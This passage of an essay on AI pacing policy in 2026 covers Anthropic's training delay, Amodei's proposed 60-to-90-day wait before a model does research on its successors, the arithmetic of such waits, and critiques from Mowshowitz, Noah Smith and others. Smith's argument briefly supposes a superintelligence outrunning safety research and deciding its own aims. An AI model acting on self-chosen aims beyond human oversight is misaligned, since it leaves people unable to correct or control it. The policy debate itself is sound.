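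One of its 22 signatories was a co-founder of Anthropic, and Anthropic's chief executive went further the same month. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) accepts much of the case for speed. He writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he expects AI to help cure most major diseases within five to ten years. But he had become convinced that capabilities were improving too fast for safety work to keep up. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes his proposal for a system of checkpoints instead of an open-ended pause. A model that reached a set level of capability would have to show particular safety properties before its developer could continue or release it. Amodei also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on common limits, which might need an exemption from competition law. He wanted governments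 to seek an agreement with China.

He published a second part on 30 November. Anthropic had postponed the first and largest stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its security and alignment work. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety and related work, and that more than 100 other employees would follow, though smaller-scale research continued. This is close to the kind of pause Bostrom prefers, in which a leading company uses its own lead to slow down.

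Amodei also set out five principles for a US law, including risk assessments before each new model is trained, independent testing, evaluators inside each company, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic already waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research on its successors, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

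Such a rule would make each round of self-improvement take at least 90 days, which rules out a finite-time singularity according to Ord's analysis. It would also delay a company more when the new model is a bigger, and so more dangerous, advance. If the new model does research 1.5 times as fast as the old one, the old model spends 90 days on work the new one could have done in 60, and the company loses 30 days. If the new model is ten times as fast, the company loses 81 days. But the rule wouldn't limit how much each round improves the next model, and with large enough gains, four rounds a year could still be far too many.

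A few hours after Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. Regulators could not yet apply such limits, because nobody has a way to measure intelligence well above the human level.

Critics attacked Amodei from both directions. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argued that the regulator is the plan's single point of failure, because Amodei devotes pages to making AI trustworthy and none to the officials who could stop it. He also expected the largest companies to write the rules and shut out newcomers. *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026) points to commercial motives, and Anthropic had listed its shares eleven days before the second essay. A commercial motive doesn't show that a proposal is bad, but it is a reason to let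 somebody other than the companies write the details.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks Anthropic is doing too little. Amodei says the company sets an example of good practice that competitors copy. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic also pushes those competitors to race by racing to build superintelligence itself, and that its standards are still far too low. He argues that it could set a good example from second place. Google's actions gave some support to his worry about racing. The company released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and one of its managers had spoken in September of early signs of recursive self-improvement.

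Noah Smith argues on Noahpinion that if AI can start an intelligence explosion once it is good enough, slowing progress would only postpone it. Halving the pace might move the date from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. He thinks only a complete halt would prevent the explosion, and he agrees with Vinge that no government could enforce one. He also expects safety research to fall behind as soon as an explosion begins, leaving the superintelligence to decide its own aims.

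Smith is probably right that slowing down can't prevent an explosion forever, but most supporters of pacing want to change what the world is like when it starts. In Bostrom's tables the best delay is often between a few months and a few years, about as long as the delay Smith says a slowdown would achieve. That time would be useful only if researchers learned something from it, such as how to check an AI system's aims before letting it design a successor. The explosion could then begin from a much safer system. Smith's argument works better against a general slowdown with no plan for the time than against one that funds this research.

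The US government has so far chosen not to slow down. In September, Donald Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*. The accord he signed with six technology companies that month was voluntary. This makes it harder for one company to wait, because its American rivals don't have to. Amodei called even six weeks "very substantial", since the leading US laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. He put their lead over Chinese models at no more than six to twelve months in most cases. If a US waiting period delayed each model by 30 days and companies built three models a year, that lead would be gone in two to four years. A single pause of 1.3 years, as in Bostrom's scenario, would use up the whole lead unless China paused too.
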